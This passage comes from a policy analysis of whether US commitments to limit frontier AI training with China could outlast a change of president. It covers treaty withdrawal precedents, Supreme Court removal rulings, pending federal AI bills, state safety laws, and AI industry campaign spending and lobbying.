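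Breach was the main reason for leaving in only two of the five cases, so China couldn't ensure that the United States stayed in an agreement just by complying with it. How quickly the United States could leave depended on the agreement's withdrawal terms, not its legal form. The Paris Agreement was never submitted to the Senate, but its members could not give notice of withdrawal during its first three years and then had to wait another year. Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017 but couldn't complete it until November 4, 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. Leaving the ABM Treaty, which 88 senators had voted for, took six months.

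### What a notice period is worth

Open withdrawal does less harm to a rival than secret cheating. Once one country gives notice, the other can go back to racing as well. It then gets P, the payoff when both sides race, instead of S, the payoff for holding back while the rival races. Let p again be the probability that the rival complies, and let q be the probability that it leaves openly, so that it cheats in secret with probability 1 − p − q. Restraint is worth choosing when

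p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p − q)(P − S)

With the payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), a government that puts p at 0.6 should race if it expects every failure to be secret. If it expects a quarter of the failures to be open withdrawals, q is 0.1 and restraint does as well as racing. Any higher share makes restraint better.

This calculation assumes that both countries start racing again from the same place, but the country that leaves can prepare before it gives notice and during the notice period. The United States began building missile defense silos in Alaska within days of the ABM Treaty's end. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended. An American president planning to leave an AI agreement could similarly have data centers ready for a large training run on the first day the agreement allowed it.

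A longer notice period would reduce that advantage and might carry the decision past an election. If an AI agreement used the Paris formula and took effect in early 2027, the United States could not leave before early 2031, halfway through the next president's term. But a country might need to leave quickly if its rival was cheating, so the agreement would need an exception for serious breaches. That exception would give a president who wanted to leave a reason to allege a breach.

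A notice period also doesn't guarantee compliance while it runs. When Trump announced the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, he said the United States would stop carrying it out that day. The country remained a member for more than three years afterwards.

The two-thirds Senate vote that makes a treaty hard to join may also make it hard to rejoin after a president withdraws. Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement within a month of taking office because he could accept it without the Senate. He never rejoined the Open Skies Treaty, and his administration told Moscow in 2021 that Russia's violations were the reason. If he had wanted to rejoin, he might have needed another two-thirds vote. In a guest contribution to Krepon's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the treaty lawyer David Koplow raised the possibility of a faster procedure. The lawyers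 at the Brookings meeting still disagreed about whether a president could rely on the Senate's original consent.

### Congress's attempts to restrict withdrawal

In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the president to notify it at least 120 days before telling the other members of the Open Skies Treaty that the United States was leaving. Trump signed the law and then ignored the requirement.

Following the requirement would have given Biden a chance to cancel the withdrawal. If Pompeo had told Congress when he announced the withdrawal on May 21, 2020, and then waited 120 days before giving the treaty's six-month notice, the notice period would have run until March 2021, after Biden took office. Instead, the United States left in November 2020. A former Canadian negotiator proposed that the remaining members pause the treaty one minute before midnight on the last day, so that Biden could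 rescind the notice. Diplomats reportedly discussed the idea, but nothing came of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*.

Presidents had long argued that they could leave treaties when Congress had not restricted them. In *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended the decision with a much broader claim. It concluded that Congress could not restrict withdrawal at all, even by requiring a waiting period, because carrying out treaties and conducting diplomacy belonged exclusively to the president.

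In 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law also denies him money for a withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to congressional committees. It seems to be the first statute forbidding a president to withdraw from a treaty on his own.

Nobody has tested the law in court. The Supreme Court generally treats presidential power as weakest when the president defies a statute. In 2012, it also ruled that courts could decide whether a foreign affairs statute, on how passports described Jerusalem, was constitutional. That ruling would help opponents of a withdrawal get around the four justices' reasoning in Goldwater. But when the passport dispute returned to the Court in 2015, the president won because the Court found that he alone could recognize foreign governments. A future president's lawyers would argue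 that leaving a treaty is a similar power.

Opponents would also have to find someone with the right to sue, which normally requires a specific harm to whoever is suing. The Brookings participants suggested Americans who work directly for NATO, perhaps fewer than 100 people, and companies with NATO contracts. Finding someone would probably be harder if a president left an AI agreement, because the companies most affected would be the labs, and withdrawal would free them from limits. Americans working for a joint inspection agency might have the right to sue.

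Congress could sue to stop a withdrawal if a majority of either house authorized the lawsuit. An early version of the NATO law set up a process for this, but the final version left it out. Lawfare argued that authorizing a lawsuit should be Congress's first step if it wanted stronger protection. For an AI agreement, Congress could go further and put both an exit rule and permission to sue in the law approving it. Trump would have to sign that law or Congress would have to override his veto, and his successor could still argue that the exit rule was unconstitutional.

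Winning such a lawsuit might achieve little. NATO's founding treaty requires few specific actions from the United States, so the Brookings participants thought a president could obey a court order and still undermine the alliance. An AI agreement with precise limits would be harder to undermine, but a president could leave inspectors' posts vacant without withdrawing from it.

Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO (Council on Foreign Relations, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*, 2026). In September a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced another bill to stop him. The bill would end any move to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*, 2026). Its sponsors apparently don't think the 2023 law is enough.

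### Does a change of leader make promises less reliable?

Research on military alliances is more encouraging than this list of withdrawals. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) asked whether frequent elections make democracies unreliable partners. They examined whether countries ended alliances early when a new leader drew support from different domestic groups than the old one had. They found that in democracies, such a change had no effect on the probability that an alliance would end before its scheduled date. They concluded that these changes do affect international cooperation but that democratic institutions moderate the effect. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) found that countries kept their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time.

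These results may not carry over to an AI agreement. Allies usually share an enemy, which gives a new leader a reason to keep the alliance, whereas the United States and China would each be making a promise to their main rival. The 2009 study also covered alliances that ended early. A president who gave six months' notice under an exit clause would be following the agreement's terms, but China would still lose the deal.

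Kenneth Schultz, who co-wrote the study of Senate ratification discussed earlier, was more pessimistic in a 2017 article on polarization. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, he argued that the United States would find it harder to make commitments to allies and adversaries because policy would swing dramatically when the other party took office. A former American diplomat drew on Schultz's work in a 2020 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, writing that "commitments expire at the end of each administration".

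The Paris Agreement and the Iran deal fit this argument. Obama made both without Congress's approval, and the first Republican to succeed him left both. The three treaties don't fit. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, Reagan the INF Treaty and George H. W. Bush Open Skies, and a later Republican president withdrew from each. Beijing therefore shouldn't assume that a Republican successor would keep an agreement made by Trump. Trump himself made four of the five decisions to leave, which makes it hard to separate the effect of polarization from one president's preferences.

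The treaties did last much longer. The ABM and INF treaties each survived about 30 years and Open Skies nearly 19, while Trump left the Iran deal less than three years after the parties concluded it. The Senate vote probably isn't the whole explanation, because a treaty needs support from both parties, and that support may be what keeps later presidents from leaving.

Other commitments have lasted longer still. Every president since Kennedy has kept the Limited Test Ban Treaty. NATO has lasted 77 years, although a president can withdraw the US on a year's notice and Trump has threatened to.

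Some promises to Beijing have also survived without being legally binding. Between 1972 and 1982, the two governments issued three joint statements on Taiwan and their wider relationship, and presidents of both parties kept affirming them. In the third, Reagan said the United States intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Later presidents kept selling weapons, and Beijing accused them of breaking the promise. The statements lasted partly because each side could interpret them differently. Joint guardrails on AI might survive in the same way, but if they were that vague, they would not limit what either country built.

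### The 2023 order on AI

The United States has already reversed its own rules on AI after a change of president. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order, a presidential instruction that needs no vote in Congress. It told the government to require companies to report when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not cap the size of models, but the 2024 Republican platform still promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025.

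If Trump made only a political commitment to Xi in Miami, he would probably need a similar order to apply it to American companies. His successor could revoke the order and drop the commitment on the same day, without giving Beijing notice.

But Trump doesn't seem to have renounced Biden's understanding with Xi that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump extended the idea in Shenzhen to other military decisions. The nuclear understanding had even less legal force than the 2023 order, but the United States gave up little under it and neither party campaigned against it. A limit on training would be more like the 2023 order, because it would restrict private companies and give the next president's supporters a reason to demand its repeal.

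## Can Congress pass AI limits that later governments cannot easily undo?

Trump could revoke Biden's AI order on his own, but a president would need Congress to repeal limits written into law. Lock-in means writing a policy into law or institutions so that later governments find it hard to undo. It can't make a limit permanent, because no Congress can bind the next one. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." Even if a law said its AI limits could never be repealed, a later Congress could repeal them by passing an ordinary law.

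### Why statutes usually last

Repealing a law takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. If Congress capped the size of training runs in 2027, and opponents of the cap won the White House, the House and 55 Senate seats in 2028, they would still need five senators from the other side to repeal it.

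In 2017 Republicans controlled both houses and the presidency, and had promised for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. They tried to do it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but lost 49 to 51. Later that year they used the same procedure to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, though the requirement to have insurance stayed in the statute. In 2025 Congress did the same to the fines on carmakers that miss fuel-economy standards. A simple majority could probably also remove the fines from an AI law while leaving the ban in place.

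The 60-vote requirement is also only a Senate rule. Senate majorities have already ended it for nominations and could end it for legislation.

Limits in an agency's regulations are easier to remove than limits in a statute. A 1996 law lets Congress overturn a recent regulation by simple majorities in both houses, with the president's signature, and Congress did so 16 times in 2017 and 2018. A ceiling on compute would therefore last longest if Congress put the number in the statute, but changing the number as training methods improved would then require 60 senators.

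### Agencies designed to outlast their creators

Congress can also create an insulated agency, whose heads, money or procedures are shielded from the president's control. The political scientist Terry Moe explained the appeal in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). The groups that win a fight over a law know that their opponents may run the government in a few years, so they prefer to fix an agency's duties in detail, even though this also limits their own control over it. But the winners usually need some of their opponents' votes, and those opponents ask for rules that make the agency slow or weak.

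McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can tilt an agency's later decisions toward the groups that supported a law, without supervising each decision, by setting whom the agency must consult, what evidence it must collect and who may sue it. A law that required a lab to publish a safety assessment and an agency to answer objections before every large training run would give critics some influence even under an administrator hostile to the limits.

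Federal agencies are less durable than people tend to think. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 percent of the federal agencies created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. His 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, found that agencies insulated from the president tended to last longer. Insulation may not be the only reason they lasted, since Congress might insulate the agencies that already have the broadest support. An agency can also survive for decades without enforcing much.

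### Slaughter and Cook

For 91 years, Congress's main way to insulate an agency was to stop the president from firing its leaders over policy. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in 2025 without citing any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

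On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to fire anyone who exercises it for him. Roberts said the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies itself, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the ruling probably ends job protection at other commissions with these powers.

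The same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to protect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Court kept her in office because he had not given her proper notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It also held that the law protecting governors from removal without cause is constitutional and that "cause" must mean something substantial. Trump may try to remove her again if he follows the right procedure.

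The majority relied on history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816, and neither was under the president's full control. Roberts also pointed to the Revolutionary War, when the currency became worthless and Congress realized that "it would have to tie its own hands" and give the power to create money to someone else.

### Could an AI regulator qualify as a second Federal Reserve?

The five justices relied on the founders' treatment of national banks and didn't create an exception for every policy that needs long-term commitment. No early Congress created an independent regulator of a dangerous technology. An AI regulator could still make a good policy argument for independence. Central banks are independent because elected leaders are tempted to take short-term growth and leave the inflation to their successors, and a president under pressure to let labs train larger models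 would face a similar temptation.

An AI regulator would also need the powers that made the FTC executive, because it would have to write technical rules, judge violations and take labs to court. Congress couldn't easily get around this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve either. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the bank regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Licensing AI models would almost certainly be such a power.

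A body that only investigates and reports has better prospects. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left open the status of offices whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature" and may serve Congress. Congress already has such a body in the Government Accountability Office. The president can't fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office could measure the compute that labs use and publish the results. That would give Beijing a source of information about American compliance that the White House didn't control. But the office couldn't punish a lab, and the president would probably claim control over any joint inspections with China as a matter of diplomacy.

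Congress might also protect officials below an agency's leadership from being fired at will. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted that *Slaughter* doesn't directly decide the status of lower-ranking officers and civil servants, but could be used to argue that the president may fire them too. Protected technical staff could make it harder to falsify or bury a finding, but they couldn't make an unwilling agency head act on it.

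### A law the president chose not to enforce

The law on TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, shows that a statute can achieve little if the president is unwilling to enforce it. Congress passed the law in April 2024 with large majorities in both houses. It barred American companies from distributing the app or hosting its data unless ByteDance sold the app's US business by January 19, 2025. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well advanced. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, 2025.

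Trump took office three days later and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then extended the pause four times. Companies that carried the app risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, which could in theory have reached $850 billion for about 170 million American users. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and others that they had broken no law and that the government was permanently giving up any claims against them. Apple and Google had removed TikTok from their app stores in January but restored it in February.

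The law did have some effect. In January 2026, about a year after the deadline, TikTok completed a deal that put its US business under a new company with mostly non-Chinese owners. ByteDance might never have agreed to that without the law's threat. But a year's delay would matter much more for a cap on training, because a lab could finish several large models in that time.

A statute therefore has to survive two risks, repeal and neglect. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that it is still law throughout the next presidency and, if it is, a 70 percent chance that the president enforces it. Persistence is then 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665. That is slightly below the trust threshold in the earlier example, even if every lab would obey and the state had no secret projects. These numbers are again illustrative, but with odds like these, making an enacted law harder to ignore may do more good than making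 it harder to repeal.

### Making a law harder to ignore

**Bans with licenses.** Congress can forbid an activity unless an agency licenses it, as it does with nuclear reactors. If a president left the agency empty, nobody could lawfully get a new license and the ban would continue. A law that allowed training until the agency objected would impose no limits if the agency were empty. This difference matters more after *Slaughter*, because a president can fire enough commissioners to leave an agency without the quorum it needs to act. A president could still appoint people who approved every application, so the statute would also need strict conditions for a license and a way to challenge licenses in court.

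Judges can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, such as publishing a rule by a fixed date, but they rarely order the government to prosecute. In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts repeated that the executive decides "how aggressively to pursue legal actions" against people who break the law. A deadline is therefore easier to enforce in court than a general duty to police AI labs.

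Congress could let private parties sue a lab that broke the cap, so that enforcement didn't depend on the Justice Department. Under the TikTok law, only the Justice Department can sue. Most people couldn't show that a training run had done them the specific harm that courts require, but a lab that obeyed the cap and lost business to a rival that broke it might be able to. Competitors would also know the technology and have money for lawyers.

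Another model is the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf for fraud and keep part of what they recover. Congress could give lab employees the same right. But a federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that these suits take executive power from the president, and *Slaughter* probably strengthens that argument.

**Separate funding** can spare a regulator from needing a vote in Congress every year, but later governments can still cut it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In 2025, Trump's acting director declined to request the bureau's next payment, and Congress used reconciliation to cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. Funding a regulator through fees paid by AI labs would have a similar weakness, and the regulator might not want its largest payers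 to shrink.

**Congress could set longer deadlines for prosecution.** The government normally has five years to bring a case for a federal crime or civil penalty. A lab that broke a cap in the first year of a friendly one-term president could therefore face charges under his successor. A ten-year deadline would let the next administration prosecute any violation from a two-term presidency. But the president can pardon federal crimes, so Congress would need civil penalties that private parties or states could also pursue.

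### What Washington can order today

No existing statute clearly lets the government order an American lab to stop training a model in the United States. A president can't gain that power just by declaring an emergency. In 1952, after Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution.

The government's most useful existing power is export control. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or, in many cases, shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. In January 2025, Biden's administration applied this requirement to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. Trump's administration dropped the rule in May. Such a rule could cut off foreign users and disrupt a lab with many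 foreign employees, but it wouldn't forbid American employees from training these models.

Two other laws have similar limits. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to fill government orders first, and Biden based his reporting requirement on it. A president might use it to claim so much computing capacity that little is left for training, though a court could see that as an abuse. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so it is poorly suited to restricting a lab that trains its own model in the United States.

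Much of the government's oversight of AI models depends on companies' cooperation. In June 2026 the White House issued an order asking for early access to models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The executive branch created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates models. Congress has not formally authorized the center, so a later president could close it without repealing a law.

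### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving the government more power over labs.

| Bill | Main restriction | Who would apply it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Permanent ban on superintelligence, temporary pause on advanced AI | A new cabinet-level agency | Announced September 3, 2026 |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Audits, incident reports and temporary emergency orders | Commerce Department | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
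| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Labs must be able to shut models down | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced July 23, 2026 |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

Only the first bill resembles a commitment to restraint. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator was running and had set clear rules. This is a good default for making limits last, because a president who refused to set up the regulator would leave the pause in force. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

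The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence is weak on enforcement and wording. The president could fire the head of a cabinet-level agency and pardon people facing the bill's prison terms of up to 20 years. An administration that opposed the ban could also say that a new model fell just short of human performance. A compute threshold would leave less room for that argument, but it would miss dangerous models that used less compute. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the bill as forthcoming. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said support for the bill was unclear because the sponsors had not released the full text.

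The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and a better chance of passing. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, and places heavier duties on labs that spend more. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This would give the federal government direct power over training, which it now lacks.

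The power would be unsuitable for a lasting cap. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Keeping a limit in place for four years would require about 16 final orders in a row, each based on an imminent danger, and a lab could challenge every one in court. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it could narrow any powers they have under other laws.

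A later administration could easily weaken the bill. A Commerce official could raise the thresholds for coverage, which would free smaller labs from the bill's duties, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The largest labs would have to hire outside organizations to assess their safety. According to *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), that duty starts no earlier than a year after the same official first licenses such an organization, so it would never begin if the official licensed none.

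Another provision is more durable because it would apply whether or not the government did anything. Starting a year after enactment, no large lab could develop or operate a covered model without filing a disclosure statement. But labs would only have to file, not get approval, and the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. That is roughly 1 percent of the minimum a lab would have to spend on AI development to count as large.

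The bill also lets state attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports sue over several of its requirements. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, but it could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration hostile to the law therefore couldn't protect a lab just by filing a case and dropping it, though it might be able to by agreeing to a weak settlement.

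According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. He also said Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting two other senior officials, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, and that fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. The bill therefore wouldn't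 stop a lab from training a larger model. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* noted that Trump's administration would decide when to use the switch. Developers might still have the switch after that administration leaves office, but a later one could choose never to order its use.

### State laws

State laws offer a different protection, because a president can't fire a state's attorney general or pardon violations of state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most capable models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 addresses much the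 same issues.

None of these laws limits how large or capable a model may become, so they would not fulfill a promise to China to limit AI. They could help show whether American labs were keeping such a promise, and labs that want to do business in California or New York have to comply no matter who is president. A state could go further and ban very large training runs, but labs could move the work elsewhere and would probably argue in court that one state was regulating the whole country's AI industry.

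Congress can remove this protection through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. It targets laws like the three already passed. Saxena reported that a broader draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would also block state laws on how companies build models, with the ban expiring after three years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one and the next president didn't enforce it, the public would have to rely mainly on state attorneys general using whatever powers the federal law had left them.

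## How do AI companies affect what Washington can promise?

Any law limiting AI labs would have to pass a Congress that the labs and their investors spend heavily to influence. They fund election campaigns, lobby on bills, supply the government with advisers, and argue that limits would let China take the lead. But the companies disagree about how strict the rules should be, and the side that wants stricter rules spent at least as much on the 2026 election as the side that opposes them.

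### Election money

Most of the AI money went through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

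Public First wants stronger AI safeguards, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a related nonprofit (WYSU, 2026), but it barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026).

| Network | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| **Public First** | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
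| **Leading the Future** | At least $54 million | 41 or 42 of 48 |

These figures come from a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit soon after the election. At that point, Leading the Future had 41 winners and two undecided races. Its candidate in one of them, Cindy Hyde-Smith, later lost the Mississippi Senate race, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, so the group's final total depends on the other race. Bloomberg reported no undecided races for Public First.

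Leading the Future's win rate looks impressive mainly because it backed so many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance. It should expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money changes no votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that shares some of Leading the Future's donors, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

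White's (2026) *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive general-election races called. Her analysis combines the two industries, and most of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race. AI groups spent about $7 million in six of the nine lost races, including some in primaries. The losses don't show that AI money drove voters away, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran (The Straits Times, *US midterms*).

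AI groups mostly avoided close general elections. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested ones by late October. Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June, when Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Fortune (2026) noted that the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favorite anyway. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

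Leading the Future may have cared less about that seat than about frightening other politicians. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White said that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. The threat is probably weaker now, because Brockman canceled a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and Stan reported that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

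The group can't count on the winning candidates it backed, either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it supported most, called for federal guardrails after winning. In Florida, it spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

AI companies and their executives also give directly to candidates who face no serious opponent. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 in donations to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to replace him in January. Both seats were safe, so the donors probably wanted access to whoever ran the House.

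AI companies' access to politicians is most useful for blocking legislation and treaties. Even if every Democrat were in favor, a bill to limit AI would need the votes of four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and a treaty would need 11.

### The fight over state laws

The companies' lobbying to preempt state AI laws shows that they can get much more from the White House than from Congress. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, with support from several large technology companies. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and failed again.

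Trump then pursued the same goal by executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's.

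None of these steps could repeal a state law, but they may have made states more cautious. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits weren't the only pressure to change it. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill even though a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

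The election, in which Democrats won the House, weakened the companies' position in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would originally have overridden some state laws. On November 19, after the election, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a revised summary of the bill, which would now let states keep any law stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast.

That change may make a bargain harder, because Congress has less to offer companies if states can always add stricter rules. Companies want a single standard badly enough that some might accept real federal limits in return for it. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that lost in Connecticut, said on December 1 that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question was whether the country had a harmonized approach (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead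 on AI Regulation*).

Trump could also veto a bill he thought too strict. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats toward lighter regulation.

### Advisers and officials

People from the industry also help the government decide what to ask Congress for. David Sacks, who said in September that the United States couldn't trust or verify Chinese restraint, is a venture capitalist. The White House gave him ethics waivers so he could work on AI policy while keeping some of his investments. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had hundreds of investments tied to AI, and he denied any conflict of interest. Sriram Krishnan, another Trump AI adviser, came from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology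 executives, including people from OpenAI and Meta, as part-time officers to advise it.

It's hard to tell how much these advisers changed policy. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order before he hired them, so he probably chose people who already agreed with him. Biden's administration did something similar when it put Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, in charge of safety at the new AI Safety Institute.

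Governments also hire from the labs because few other people understand the most capable models. An agency checking compliance with a training cap would need engineers who know how labs might hide a training run, and most of those engineers work for the companies the agency would inspect.

### The argument about China

The industry's most common argument against regulation is that China would benefit. Companies say that 50 sets of state rules would slow American development and give China an edge, according to The Next Web (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Leading the Future group ran an ad in Texas for a Republican who supported technology investment to "defeat China". The ad didn't mention AI.

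The argument that limits on AI would help China get ahead makes sense if only the United States adopts them, but it's much weaker if China obeys them too. Companies would then have to argue that China would cheat, and better verification could address that concern. Until an agreement exists, however, the argument discourages politicians from seeking one, because a senator who has campaigned on beating China will find it awkward to vote for an agreement with Beijing.

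Companies also cite the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, says that selling them to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic wants strict export controls so that Chinese labs have less computing power. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia earns money from Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. Either argument may still be right, but the companies' interests are a reason to check both against independent evidence.

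### Nvidia and the chip rules

Chip exports are the clearest case of a company getting a president to relax an AI-related limit. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with the Biden administration's 2023 rules.

| Date | Decision | Good for Nvidia? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | License required to sell the H20 to China | No | Security concerns, trade war |
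| **July–August 2025** | H20 sales allowed, with 15% of revenue going to the US government | Yes | Talks over Chinese rare-earth minerals |
| **December 2025** | Trump agrees to sales of the much stronger H200, with a 25% cut | Yes | Trade truce, revenue |
| **November 2026** | Tighter limits, including on chips rented abroad | No | Suspected smuggling, pressure from Congress |

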